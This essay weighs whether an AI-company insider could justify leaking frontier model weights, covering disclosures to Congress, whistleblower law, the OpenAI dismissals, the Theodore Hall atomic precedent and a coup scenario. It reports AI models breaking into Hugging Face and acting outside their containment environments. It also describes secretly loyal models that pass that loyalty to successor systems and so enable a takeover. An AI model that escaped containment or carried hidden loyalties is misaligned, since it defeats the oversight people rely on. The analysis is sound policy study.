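Several recent disclosures put pressure on AI companies without releasing a model. In 2024, OpenAI employees said the company had rushed safety tests of its latest model. The Washington Post reported this on 12 July, and five senators wrote to Altman on 22 July (Whistleblower Network News, *Following Whistleblower Disclosure, Senators Demand Answers from OpenAI*). Staff also complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission about OpenAI's restrictive severance and secrecy agreements, and Senator Chuck Grassley took up the issue (Press Herald, *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it's not silencing staff*, 2024).

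In March 2026 a wrong setting in Anthropic's publishing system exposed nearly 3,000 internal documents, including draft blog posts about an unreleased model, Claude Mythos. The drafts described the model as far ahead of any other in hacking. The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026) reports that Anthropic then confirmed it was testing the model. The public learned of a dangerous capability before Anthropic had planned to announce it, and no attacker gained the capability. But the drafts were Anthropic's description of its own product and contained little that an outsider could check. Anthropic announced the model soon afterwards, so it is hard to attribute any later political reaction to the drafts.

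The disclosures of July 2026 had a much larger effect. OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models had broken into Hugging Face, and two days later Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI’s Recent Cyber Incident Has House Lawmakers Eyeing An ‘AI Kill Switch’* reports that the bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a developer to slow down or shut off a model that could cause a catastrophe. A developer that disobeyed could face fines of up to $20 million a day.

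On 3 August the Republican chairman and the senior Democrat of a House cybersecurity subcommittee requested a briefing from OpenAI (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, *Ogles and Ramirez Request Briefing from OpenAI Following Serious AI Security Incident*, 2026). A week later Representative Greg Casar led 28 members of Congress in a demand for more information (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, *Casar Leads Demand for Information From Open AI About Security Incident*, 2026). In September, Hawley opened a Senate inquiry and sent OpenAI 16 detailed questions (Reuters, *US senators call for AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings*, 2026).

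| What came out | A response in Congress | Time between them |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA's weights, March 2023 | Letter from two senators | 95 days |
| Report on rushed safety tests, July 2024 | Letter from five senators | 10 days |
| OpenAI's disclosure of the break-in, July 2026 | Bipartisan request for a briefing | 13 days |
| Report on ignored employees, September 2026 | Letter from 20 House Democrats | 30 days |

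The table shows that legislators respond to information even when they don't have the model. It doesn't prove that information works faster than a leak, because Congress paid far more attention to AI in 2026 than in early 2023.

A supporter of leaking could fairly object that the July case was more than information, because a company had suffered a real attack. This supports the view that events persuade people more than predictions do. But the public learned about the attack from reports by the companies and outside investigators. An insider who knew of a similar incident could have told the authorities without giving anyone the model.

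The reaction to Jacob Coxon came closer to being about testimony alone. Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, left the industry in September 2026 and publicly accused Anthropic and OpenAI of racing ahead irresponsibly. Lawmakers who seldom speak about AI called for new rules, and the response was broader than after earlier warnings by staff (The Straits Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers’ safety warnings*). But the July attack had contributed to both the reaction and Coxon's decision to resign.

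### Which of these responses had other causes

Some of the government action that followed the disclosures was already under way. Lieu and Moran introduced their bill so quickly that they had probably been working on it beforehand. California enacted rules for independent AI auditors in the same week as Coxon's warning, but the legislature must have passed them earlier. Axios reported that the Federal Trade Commission's investigation of AI developers, which became public in September, had begun before OpenAI disclosed the break-in. A leak would call for the same caution, because people would be quick to credit it with bills already in progress.

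The attention did not quickly produce a federal law on frontier models either. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the form of any congressional action was still unclear on 1 December, more than four months after OpenAI's disclosure. Representative Lori Trahan was reworking one of the leading bills, the FRONTIER Act, possibly without her Republican co-author. OpenAI had endorsed that bill's requirement for independent audits, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. Agreeing on a bill can take months even when a leading developer supports it.

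Haste could also produce a worse law. The new draft of the FRONTIER Act would override only less strict state laws, but a federal law that also overrode stricter ones could leave some states with weaker rules than before. State bills can also get weaker before they pass. According to Transformer, an earlier version of California's SB 53 would have made companies publish reports on the risks of their internal models, but legislators let them file the reports privately after companies objected.

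### What a law could do about copies already released

Most of the measures under discussion depend on a developer controlling its model. If the model's weights leaked, they would still apply to the developer and to later models, but they would do little about the leaked copies.

| Measure | Hosted model | Leaked copies |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency shutdown order | The developer can switch the model off | The developer has nothing to switch off |
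| Independent audit | Auditors can find a danger before release | Auditors can describe the danger but can't contain it |
| Incident reporting | The developer has records to report from | Few holders would keep records or report themselves |
| Licence | The government can withdraw it | Law-abiding companies stop using the model |

An insider who leaked a model to bring about a law like the AI Kill Switch Act would put that model beyond the law's main power. The Act would apply to models that cost more than $100 million in computing power to train and to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from them. A criminal group running a leaked copy would earn far less than that, and wouldn't obey an order under the Act anyway.

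Congress could make it illegal to host or possess leaked weights, but that would have little effect in countries that refused to cooperate.

Laws also take time to come into force. Illinois had signed its AI safety law, SB 315, by July 2026, but its requirement for outside audits begins only in January 2028. Recipients could run a leaked model for that whole period. Anyone arguing for a leak therefore has to count the leaked model as a loss and base the case on later, stronger models that a law might still control.

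### Where an insider can take evidence

Legal protection for AI whistleblowers exists but has large gaps. SB 53 forbids large developers in California to punish some employees who report a catastrophic danger. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) points out that the danger must involve a risk of more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who the law protects. The final text covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who came across a danger while doing other work might have no protection.

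SB 53 protects reports to the authorities and to people inside the company who can investigate or correct the problem, but not conversations with journalists or outside researchers. The authorities may also be unable to do much with a report. Mackenzie Arnold, quoted in Transformer, thought that even the break-in at Hugging Face seemingly wouldn't count as a reportable incident under the laws of California, New York or Illinois.

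No federal law specifically protects AI employees. The main federal whistleblower statute covers government staff, and employees of private companies are usually protected only if they report a specific kind of wrongdoing. Sayidali and colleagues explain that someone who had foreseen the July break-in and told the government might not have been protected, because a dangerous model isn't necessarily illegal.

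Senator Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act would fill much of this gap. It would protect people who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security, even if nobody broke a law. Grassley introduced it in May 2025. He tried to pass it by unanimous consent in September 2026, but it was still pending in November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). He and Senator Chris Coons had also proposed adding similar protections to the annual defence bill. The Senate voted in July not to begin debate on that bill, for reasons unrelated to AI, as MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports.

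The European Union's AI Act extends the bloc's existing whistleblower directive to people who report breaches of the Act. This protection has the same weakness as many American laws, since a model can be dangerous without breaching any rule.

Members of Congress can receive evidence and ask companies about it, but companies don't always answer. Casar (2026) told Anthropic in September that its reply about break-ins by its models was insufficient. The company hadn't released its logs or said how often in the past year its internal models had acted outside the environments meant to contain them. He made a similar complaint to OpenAI.

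A congressional committee can force a company to hand over its records by issuing a subpoena, which a letter can't do even if 28 members sign it. Democrats won majorities in both houses in November 2026, and several of them promised investigations of AI companies. An insider could help such an investigation a great deal by telling investigators which records exist and what to ask for.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

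Even insiders who keep the weights secret can lose their jobs. OpenAI dismissed the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang on 1 October 2026. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* reports that OpenAI had been looking for the source of a September article on the design of its Astra model. The company suspected the three of passing design details to an outside safety researcher.

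According to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal report, security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones. The staff found that some of the three had turned on disappearing messages in their chats with the outside researcher. OpenAI dismissed the three a week later.

OpenAI and the dismissed researchers give incompatible accounts. OpenAI says it found a "significant breach of trust" and violations of clear policies on sensitive information. It denied ever having dismissed anyone for raising concerns, in a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. The researchers deny sharing confidential information with outsiders. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the July break-in.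 He says the company told him it was dismissing him for how he communicated with METR, and gave him no details and nothing in writing.

Wang was told the reason was her access to an executive's email. She says she had once needed the access for work and couldn't get the IT department to remove it. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), OpenAI replied that all three had broken its policies more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator.

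OpenAI hasn't published its evidence, so outsiders can't tell whether this was retaliation. Someone might use disappearing messages to hide a leak or just to keep a conversation private. Either way, staff who talk to outside evaluators may become more cautious.

Lawful routes still seem to be open, though an insider could conclude that they are closing and that only a leak is left. The three researchers made their concerns public after they lost their jobs, and Congress noticed. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that on 29 October, 20 House Democrats asked OpenAI to promise not to dismiss employees for sharing safety information. They also wanted OpenAI to keep its most capable models paused until independent oversight was in place.

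The case also suggests how companies would react to a leak of weights. A suspected leak of design details was enough for OpenAI to search for contacts with outside researchers. After a leak of the model itself, many developers would probably cut back such contacts, with a better excuse for doing so. Employees with evidence of a real danger would then find it harder to get outsiders to examine it.

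### What outsiders could learn only from the weights

People with a leaked model could test it without trusting the developer or anyone the developer had chosen. They could ask questions the company had never thought of, repeat one another's experiments and study the model's internal workings. Documents allow none of this, and a company can claim that the whistleblower picked the worst results.

Supervised testing can provide much of the same evidence while the weights stay on the developer's computers. Outsiders choose the tests, the developer switches off the safeguards, and officials can watch the model work. UK AISI and CAISI had already tested American models with safeguards off when they compared them with Kimi K3. A legislator who doubted a written warning could watch such a demonstration.

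How much testers learn depends on the access they get. In October 2026 Anthropic announced it would give METR staff "employee-like access" to its systems, but it excluded information on model architectures because it considered the risk of leaks too high. OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research staff assess its safety systems in a pilot project, and METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings METR could share. If a company refuses access altogether, supervised testing can't replace what people would learn from a leak. A law requiring independent audits would remove much of that difficulty, which is one reason to bring legislators evidence that it is needed.

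A leak would also prove that the developer couldn't protect its weights, but people can expose weak security without publishing what it was supposed to protect. In July 2026 three researchers from the security firm Hacktron AI broke into the accounts of several OpenAI employees and reached some of the company's internal code. They told OpenAI, which thanked them and took steps against similar attacks.

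Some of the most useful facts aren't in the weights. Nobody could have learned from a leaked copy of OpenAI's model that two employees had warned executives about it, or that the executives had replied that the tests needed to move fast. In October, the House Democrats complained that OpenAI had left those warnings out of its August reply to Congress. They knew about the warnings because reporters had seen the emails.

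## Whether a leak could end a dangerous monopoly

New laws would do little to stop a company or faction that was about to become more powerful than the government. An insider who saw this coming might decide that leaking the weights was the lesser evil, because although criminals and hostile states would get a dangerous model, no single group could use it to rule everyone else permanently.

### How a small group could take over

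Soldiers or other elites seized power in more than 200 coups between 1950 and 2010, according to *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, Forethought, 2025). Ten soldiers were enough in Ghana in 1981. But even a small group of plotters needs the rest of the army to stand aside, and the new ruler needs soldiers, officials and workers to keep doing their jobs. The paper warns that AI could remove this check if it becomes far more capable than the systems of 2025 and surpasses top human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy and hacking.

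Such systems could help a small group in three ways. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI that obeyed no one else. A company's chief executive could have AI systems build successors that were secretly loyal to that executive, and these could pass the loyalty on to later systems until the military's systems had it too. Or a few people could keep the best model for themselves and use it to outwit or disarm everyone else.

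The argument for a leak rests mainly on the danger of exclusive access. Forethought says that if everyone had the same capabilities, a small group would find it hard to take over a country, because others could keep the group in check. It expects access to narrow as training costs rise, and governments may merge projects. The first company to automate AI research might also pull far ahead of its competitors.

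No company had that kind of lead in 2026. Several American developers were close together, and open-weight models followed within months. The argument therefore applies to a future in which one company's lead has grown much larger, perhaps quickly and without outsiders noticing.

### What people who fear concentration recommend

The people who have written most about this danger generally want wider access without a leak. Forethought recommends that developers share capabilities with several independent groups, such as auditors, legislators from more than one party, and journalists. It would make capabilities like strategy and persuasion public where possible, because it thinks a catastrophe from sharing them is unlikely. It would restrict the most dangerous hacking and weapons capabilities, and it wants security strong enough to stop even senior executives from gaining unauthorised access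 to models without guardrails. A leak would release all of these capabilities together, because the same file contains them.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, once thought that openness would do harm by intensifying the AI race. In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, he explains that he changed his mind because rivals will probably race as hard as they can anyway. He now wants the public to know what the latest systems can do. He also wants at least ten thousand outside researchers to have monitored access to any model a company uses internally, but he doesn't want terrorists to have the weights.

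Konwinski (2026) writes in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* that "good intentions are not a governance system". He proposes a research commons with enough resources to compete with the big companies, but rejects the idea of openness at all costs. He objects that leaders of AI companies assumed a decision was theirs to make, and the same objection applies to an employee who leaks a model.

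Defenders of open-weight models also see them as a check on power. The industry letter of July 2026, quoted by Willison, warns that closed models leave critical technology "in the hands of a few providers". CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says open models may reduce the concentration of power because more people can do research without relying on a handful of companies, but warns that hostile states and criminals can also use them. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* compares the choice between open and closed models to one between being free yeomen and corporate serfs, though it says there are other, harder ways to stay free.

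All of these sources are about models that developers choose to publish. One defender of open-weight models, the programmer antirez, does discuss leaks of closed models, and points out that a leak needs only one person with access and "the wrong goals".

*Open source weaponry* (2025), an internet forum post, comes closest to endorsing a leak. Its author accepts that dangerous technology may become public if this is a by-product of leaks that also reveal an organisation's values and how it makes decisions. The public could then shut the organisation down or replace it. The author would prefer a worldwide halt to superhuman AI but, if someone builds it anyway, wants several organisations to have it, with public information about each. Leaked weights would spread the capability without revealing the information that is supposed to keep its holders in check.

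*When is it important that open-weight models aren't released* gives somewhat more support to the case for leaking. It argues that open-weight models reduce the risk of a coup by making society more aware of what AI can do. It weighs this benefit against the harm from misuse, which it predicts will grow as models improve.

### Theodore Hall and the American atomic monopoly

The closest precedent is Theodore Hall, who in 1944 was a 19-year-old physicist at Los Alamos, the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs. The Los Angeles Times article *Spy Suspect Says He Feared Nuke 'Monopoly' in 1944* quotes a statement he gave more than 50 years later to Joseph Albright and Marcia Kunstel, who were writing a book about him. Hall said he had worried about what the United States might do with a monopoly of atomic weapons if a depression followed the war. He said he had meant only to tell a Soviet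 agent that the bomb project existed, and had expected "a very limited contact".

According to the book, Hall met his old Harvard roommate, Saville Sax, in New Mexico in late 1944 and gave him a written description of implosion, a new way to set off an atomic bomb. Sax took it to a Soviet officer in New York. Hall's statement did not admit any specific act of espionage, but Soviet cables decoded by the US government and published in the 1990s named him as a source. He also told Albright and Kunstel that he had been wrong about the nature of the Soviet state, though he still thought he had been essentially right.

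The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949. The Federation of American Scientists wrote in 1994 that, by some estimates, scientists who spied for Moscow may together have saved its bomb programme about two years. But at the end of the war, most American atomic scientists had expected the Soviet Union to need four or five years, and it took four. Few of them knew about the spying, so if their forecast was sound, the spies saved a year at most.

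Hall's own share was probably smaller still. Klaus Fuchs, a more senior physicist at Los Alamos, independently gave the Soviet Union a fuller account of the same design, so it would have reached Moscow without Hall. Hall's information did come first, according to Albright and Kunstel, and having two sources helped Soviet scientists trust what they received.

People who think Hall was right argue that the Soviet bomb restrained the United States. The Federation of American Scientists suggests that some of the spies may have wanted a balance of terror to prevent a Western attack. The United States did not use atomic weapons in the Korean War, which began ten months after the Soviet test, and American leaders worried about a wider war with the Soviet Union. If the monopoly had lasted until 1951, they might have felt freer to use the bomb.

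But the United States had also held back while it was the only country with the bomb, even when the Soviet Union blockaded Berlin in 1948. In 1950 it had roughly 300 atomic bombs to the Soviet Union's five or so, nowhere near parity. The postwar depression Hall feared also never came.

The other interpretation is that the Soviet bomb sped up the arms race. In October 1949, a committee of scientists chaired by Robert Oppenheimer advised the American government against a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb. On 31 January 1950, five months after the Soviet test, President Truman ordered work on the bomb to go ahead. Galison and Bernstein (1989) describe a debate about whether such a bomb was possible or moral, and whether the country could refuse to build it given its fears about Stalin and his physicists. The Soviet test made those fears much harder to dismiss. In November 1952 the United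 States exploded a hydrogen device hundreds of times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, and the Soviet Union tested a comparable design three years later.

American physicists had been discussing a hydrogen bomb since 1942, so the United States might well have built one anyway. If the spies saved the Soviet Union one or two years, they may have affected the timing of Truman's decision more than its outcome. Both interpretations could also be true, since a country may become more cautious about using its weapons while hurrying to build bigger ones. The case doesn't show whether breaking a monopoly makes the world safer or more dangerous.

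Hall informed only the Soviet Union, which kept the secret and still needed uranium, reactors and several years of work to build a weapon. Anyone with enough chips could start using a publicly leaked model within days. Hall also bypassed the American institutions that might have restrained the government he feared. Kokotajlo notes in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* that Stalin knew more about the Manhattan Project than Congress did.

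### What the monopolist would keep

A monopolist's advantage comes from more than its model's weights. *Rogue AGI Embodies Valuable Intellectual Property* attributes an imaginary AI company's future revenue to the weights, the hardware that runs the model and the systems that deliver it to customers, among other things. A leak gives others a copy of the weights, but the company keeps everything else, including its staff and whatever model it is training next.

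Each holder's hardware determines how many copies of a model it can run at once. Suppose the leading developer has enough chips for 400,000 copies, a rival developer has enough for 250,000, a foreign state has enough for 100,000, and everyone else with spare chips has enough for 10,000 combined. If they all used these chips only for the leaked model, the copies would be divided as follows.

| Holder | Share of copies before the leak | Share after the leak |
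|---|---|---|
| Leading developer | 100% | 53% |
| Rival developer | 0% | 33% |
| Foreign state | 0% | 13% |
| Everyone else | 0% | 1% |

In this invented example, the leader no longer has the only copies after the leak, but nearly all of the others belong to two organisations that were already powerful. Universities, small companies and campaign groups would gain very little power of their own. Forethought argues that sharing a model by agreement has the same limit, because a few people who controlled most of the chips could still have exclusive use of its best capabilities.

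The balance might not last, either. If the leader finishes a much better model three months later, it again holds every copy of the best model. The rival could use the leaked model to speed up its own research, but small holders lack the computing power to do that. Astral Codex Ten describes this limit as reassuring, because people with open weights can use a model but can't improve it as a frontier developer could. But the limit is a problem for an insider who hopes to break a monopoly.

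Rough equality may not be necessary, though. Defenders with 250,000 copies could look for hidden flaws in government systems or warn officials about a plot, even if the plotters had more copies. A few atomic bombs can deter a country that has hundreds, because each one can destroy a city. It is unclear whether a small number of AI copies could deter anyone. One successful hack can do great damage, but a side with 40 times as many copies can search for and repair its own flaws much faster.

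Some of the groups that would need to resist a coup might not use the model, and a leak would not change that. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Davidson said that would-be rulers might gain an advantage simply by relying on their AI systems while politicians ignored or distrusted theirs.

The foreign state in the table may be the most worrying recipient. 80,000 Hours reports that the United States has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power as China, so China could run far fewer copies of a leaked model than American companies combined. But it could still run a great many without having to train the model first. In his July 2026 post for Anthropic, Amodei said his main concern was that an authoritarian government would build more powerful AI than the United States and use it for permanent military superiority or severe repression. He thinks China can't do this without American chips.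 A leak wouldn't supply those chips, but it would let China run a better model on the chips it already had.

Leaks might discourage a monopoly before it exists. *Increasing model weight security might incentivize racing* argues that if a loser can easily steal the winner's weights, winning is worth less and there is less reason to race. The post presents this effect as plausible but doesn't claim it is likely. It would also require developers to expect leaks in advance. After a single leak, a developer would probably spend more on security and give fewer employees access, which would further concentrate control of its next model.

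### Four conditions for an exception

None of this rules out a case in which a leak would be the lesser evil. Such a case would have to meet four conditions:

1. There is strong evidence that a particular person or group is about to seize lasting power.
2. The leaked weights would restore a balance that could stop them.
3. The harm from everyone else's use of the model would be tolerable compared with the harm from the seizure of power.
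4. No narrower remedy would work, such as giving evidence to courts, legislators or the press.

Suppose an engineer at the leading developer finds examples in a new model's training records that teach it to obey the chief executive over everyone else, including the company's board. The army will start using the model to control armed drones in six weeks, and the engineer suspects a coup.

#### How strong the evidence is

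The discovery is alarming but has other possible explanations. The company may want one person to be able to stop the model in an emergency, or researchers may have given it a false loyalty to test whether auditors can find one. Davidson told 80,000 Hours that the evidence before an AI-enabled coup is likely to be ambiguous. He expects people to gather power gradually, through steps they can defend on other grounds, and perhaps to consider a coup only near the end.

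The engineer can estimate how much the discovery should change their mind. Say that before finding the examples, they would have put the chance of a plot at 0.1%. Say also that someone looking through the records would find such examples in 90% of companies with a plot and in 2% of companies without one. The chance of a plot is then

0.001 × 0.9 ÷ (0.001 × 0.9 + 0.999 × 0.02) ≈ 4%.

A second discovery of the same strength, such as deleted records of who had added the examples, would raise it much further.

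| Chance of a plot at the start | After one discovery | After two |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 4% | 67% |
| 1% | 31% | 95% |

The last column assumes that the discoveries are independent, but they may not be. Researchers running a secret test of the auditors might both add the examples and delete the records. A trusted colleague might know about such a test or have noticed something else that supports the engineer's suspicion. Asking one also helps protect against the unilateralist's curse, but it is risky if the colleague is part of the plot. Davidson points out that there may be no other plotters, because one person with control of the AI could create the secret loyalty alone.

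#### Whether the weights would restore a balance

A leak probably wouldn't end the monopoly in this case. The chief executive's power would come from drones that obeyed their orders, and the drones would keep obeying no matter how many people had the weights. If the altered model leaked, other people's copies might also be loyal to the chief executive. The interviewer at 80,000 Hours pointed out that spreading a model widely doesn't protect anyone if every copy secretly serves the same person, and Davidson agreed.

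A leak would help more against a plot that relied on exclusive access, such as a chief executive's plan to use the model to hack the military. The military could use the same model to find some of the flaws in its systems first, if it got the model in time and had the chips to run it. But the company, a court or the government could arrange access for officials without a public leak.

Outsiders could also examine the leaked weights for a hidden loyalty, but the weights file doesn't contain the training data, the code or the record of changes. Forethought says auditors should ideally see these too, because they make some ways of hiding a loyalty much easier to detect. The engineer has already seen the training examples, which are better evidence of a plot than the model is.

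#### Whether the misuse would be tolerable

A model that could help someone take over a country would probably be very good at hacking, designing weapons or both. Leaking it would give strangers those abilities before anyone had prepared for them. An insider could still reasonably accept several months of serious attacks to prevent a permanent dictatorship. A high risk of an engineered pandemic would be much harder to accept, and the insider might not know whether the model made such attacks or a pandemic more likely.

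The size of the benefit also depends on the second condition. If a leak had only a one in ten chance of stopping the coup, people would suffer both the attacks and the dictatorship nine times out of ten.

#### Whether something narrower would work

This condition fails most easily. The army can postpone the drones if it learns what is in the training records, and six weeks is enough time to tell it. The company's board, a congressional committee or a judge could also demand an explanation. An engineer who reports the evidence may have incomplete legal protection, but one who leaks the weights would have even less. The plot also depends on the army not knowing about the loyalty, so revealing the evidence would do more to stop the plot than leaking the weights could.

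Some remedies would be too slow. Forethought notes that complex antitrust cases often take years, and that American law allows a monopoly if the company hasn't behaved anti-competitively. A chief executive could also use the company's money and influence to delay a new law. These are good reasons not to rely on the government to break up the company, but the engineer only needs to stop one deployment.

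The case is harder if the president is part of the plot. In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, Kokotajlo explains why a company's leaders might bring the president in early. If they kept the project secret from the president, a whistleblower could alarm the White House into shutting it down. A president who already supported it would be more likely to see the whistleblower as a traitor. The government could then discredit the evidence, and officials who wanted to act might lack the power.

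The engineer could still go to the courts, Congress, the press and military officers who would refuse an illegal order. Foreign governments are a weaker hope. Davidson told 80,000 Hours that they rarely manage to reverse coups even in weak countries, and the United States has nuclear weapons.

If all of these had failed or joined the plot, the fourth condition would hold. But the second would then be harder to meet, because a government that controlled the courts could forbid American companies to run the leaked model and seize their chips if they disobeyed. These companies have most of the computing power that could balance the leader's. Foreign governments and companies outside American control would be best able to use the model. Some of them might help resist the new regime, but others might use the model to strengthen a dictatorship of their own.

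### How sure an insider could be

An engineer who was 80% sure of each condition, given that the previous ones held, would be 41% sure of all four (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). Even when the alternative is permanent dictatorship, that chance has to be weighed against the harm if a condition is false. If the fourth is false, the engineer has caused all the harm of a leak when a document would have stopped the coup. If the second is false, the coup goes ahead and other dangerous people have the model too.

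The engineer can read the training records and ask colleagues about them, but can't easily find out whether a rival has enough free chips, whether a foreign state would use the model to resist the coup or for its own conquests, or whether a judge they have never met would act in time. They can test the last by taking the evidence to a court or legislator, though the plotters might find out and revoke the engineer's access. Hall made guesses about a foreign government at 19, with far less information than a modern intelligence service has, and later admitted he had misjudged it.
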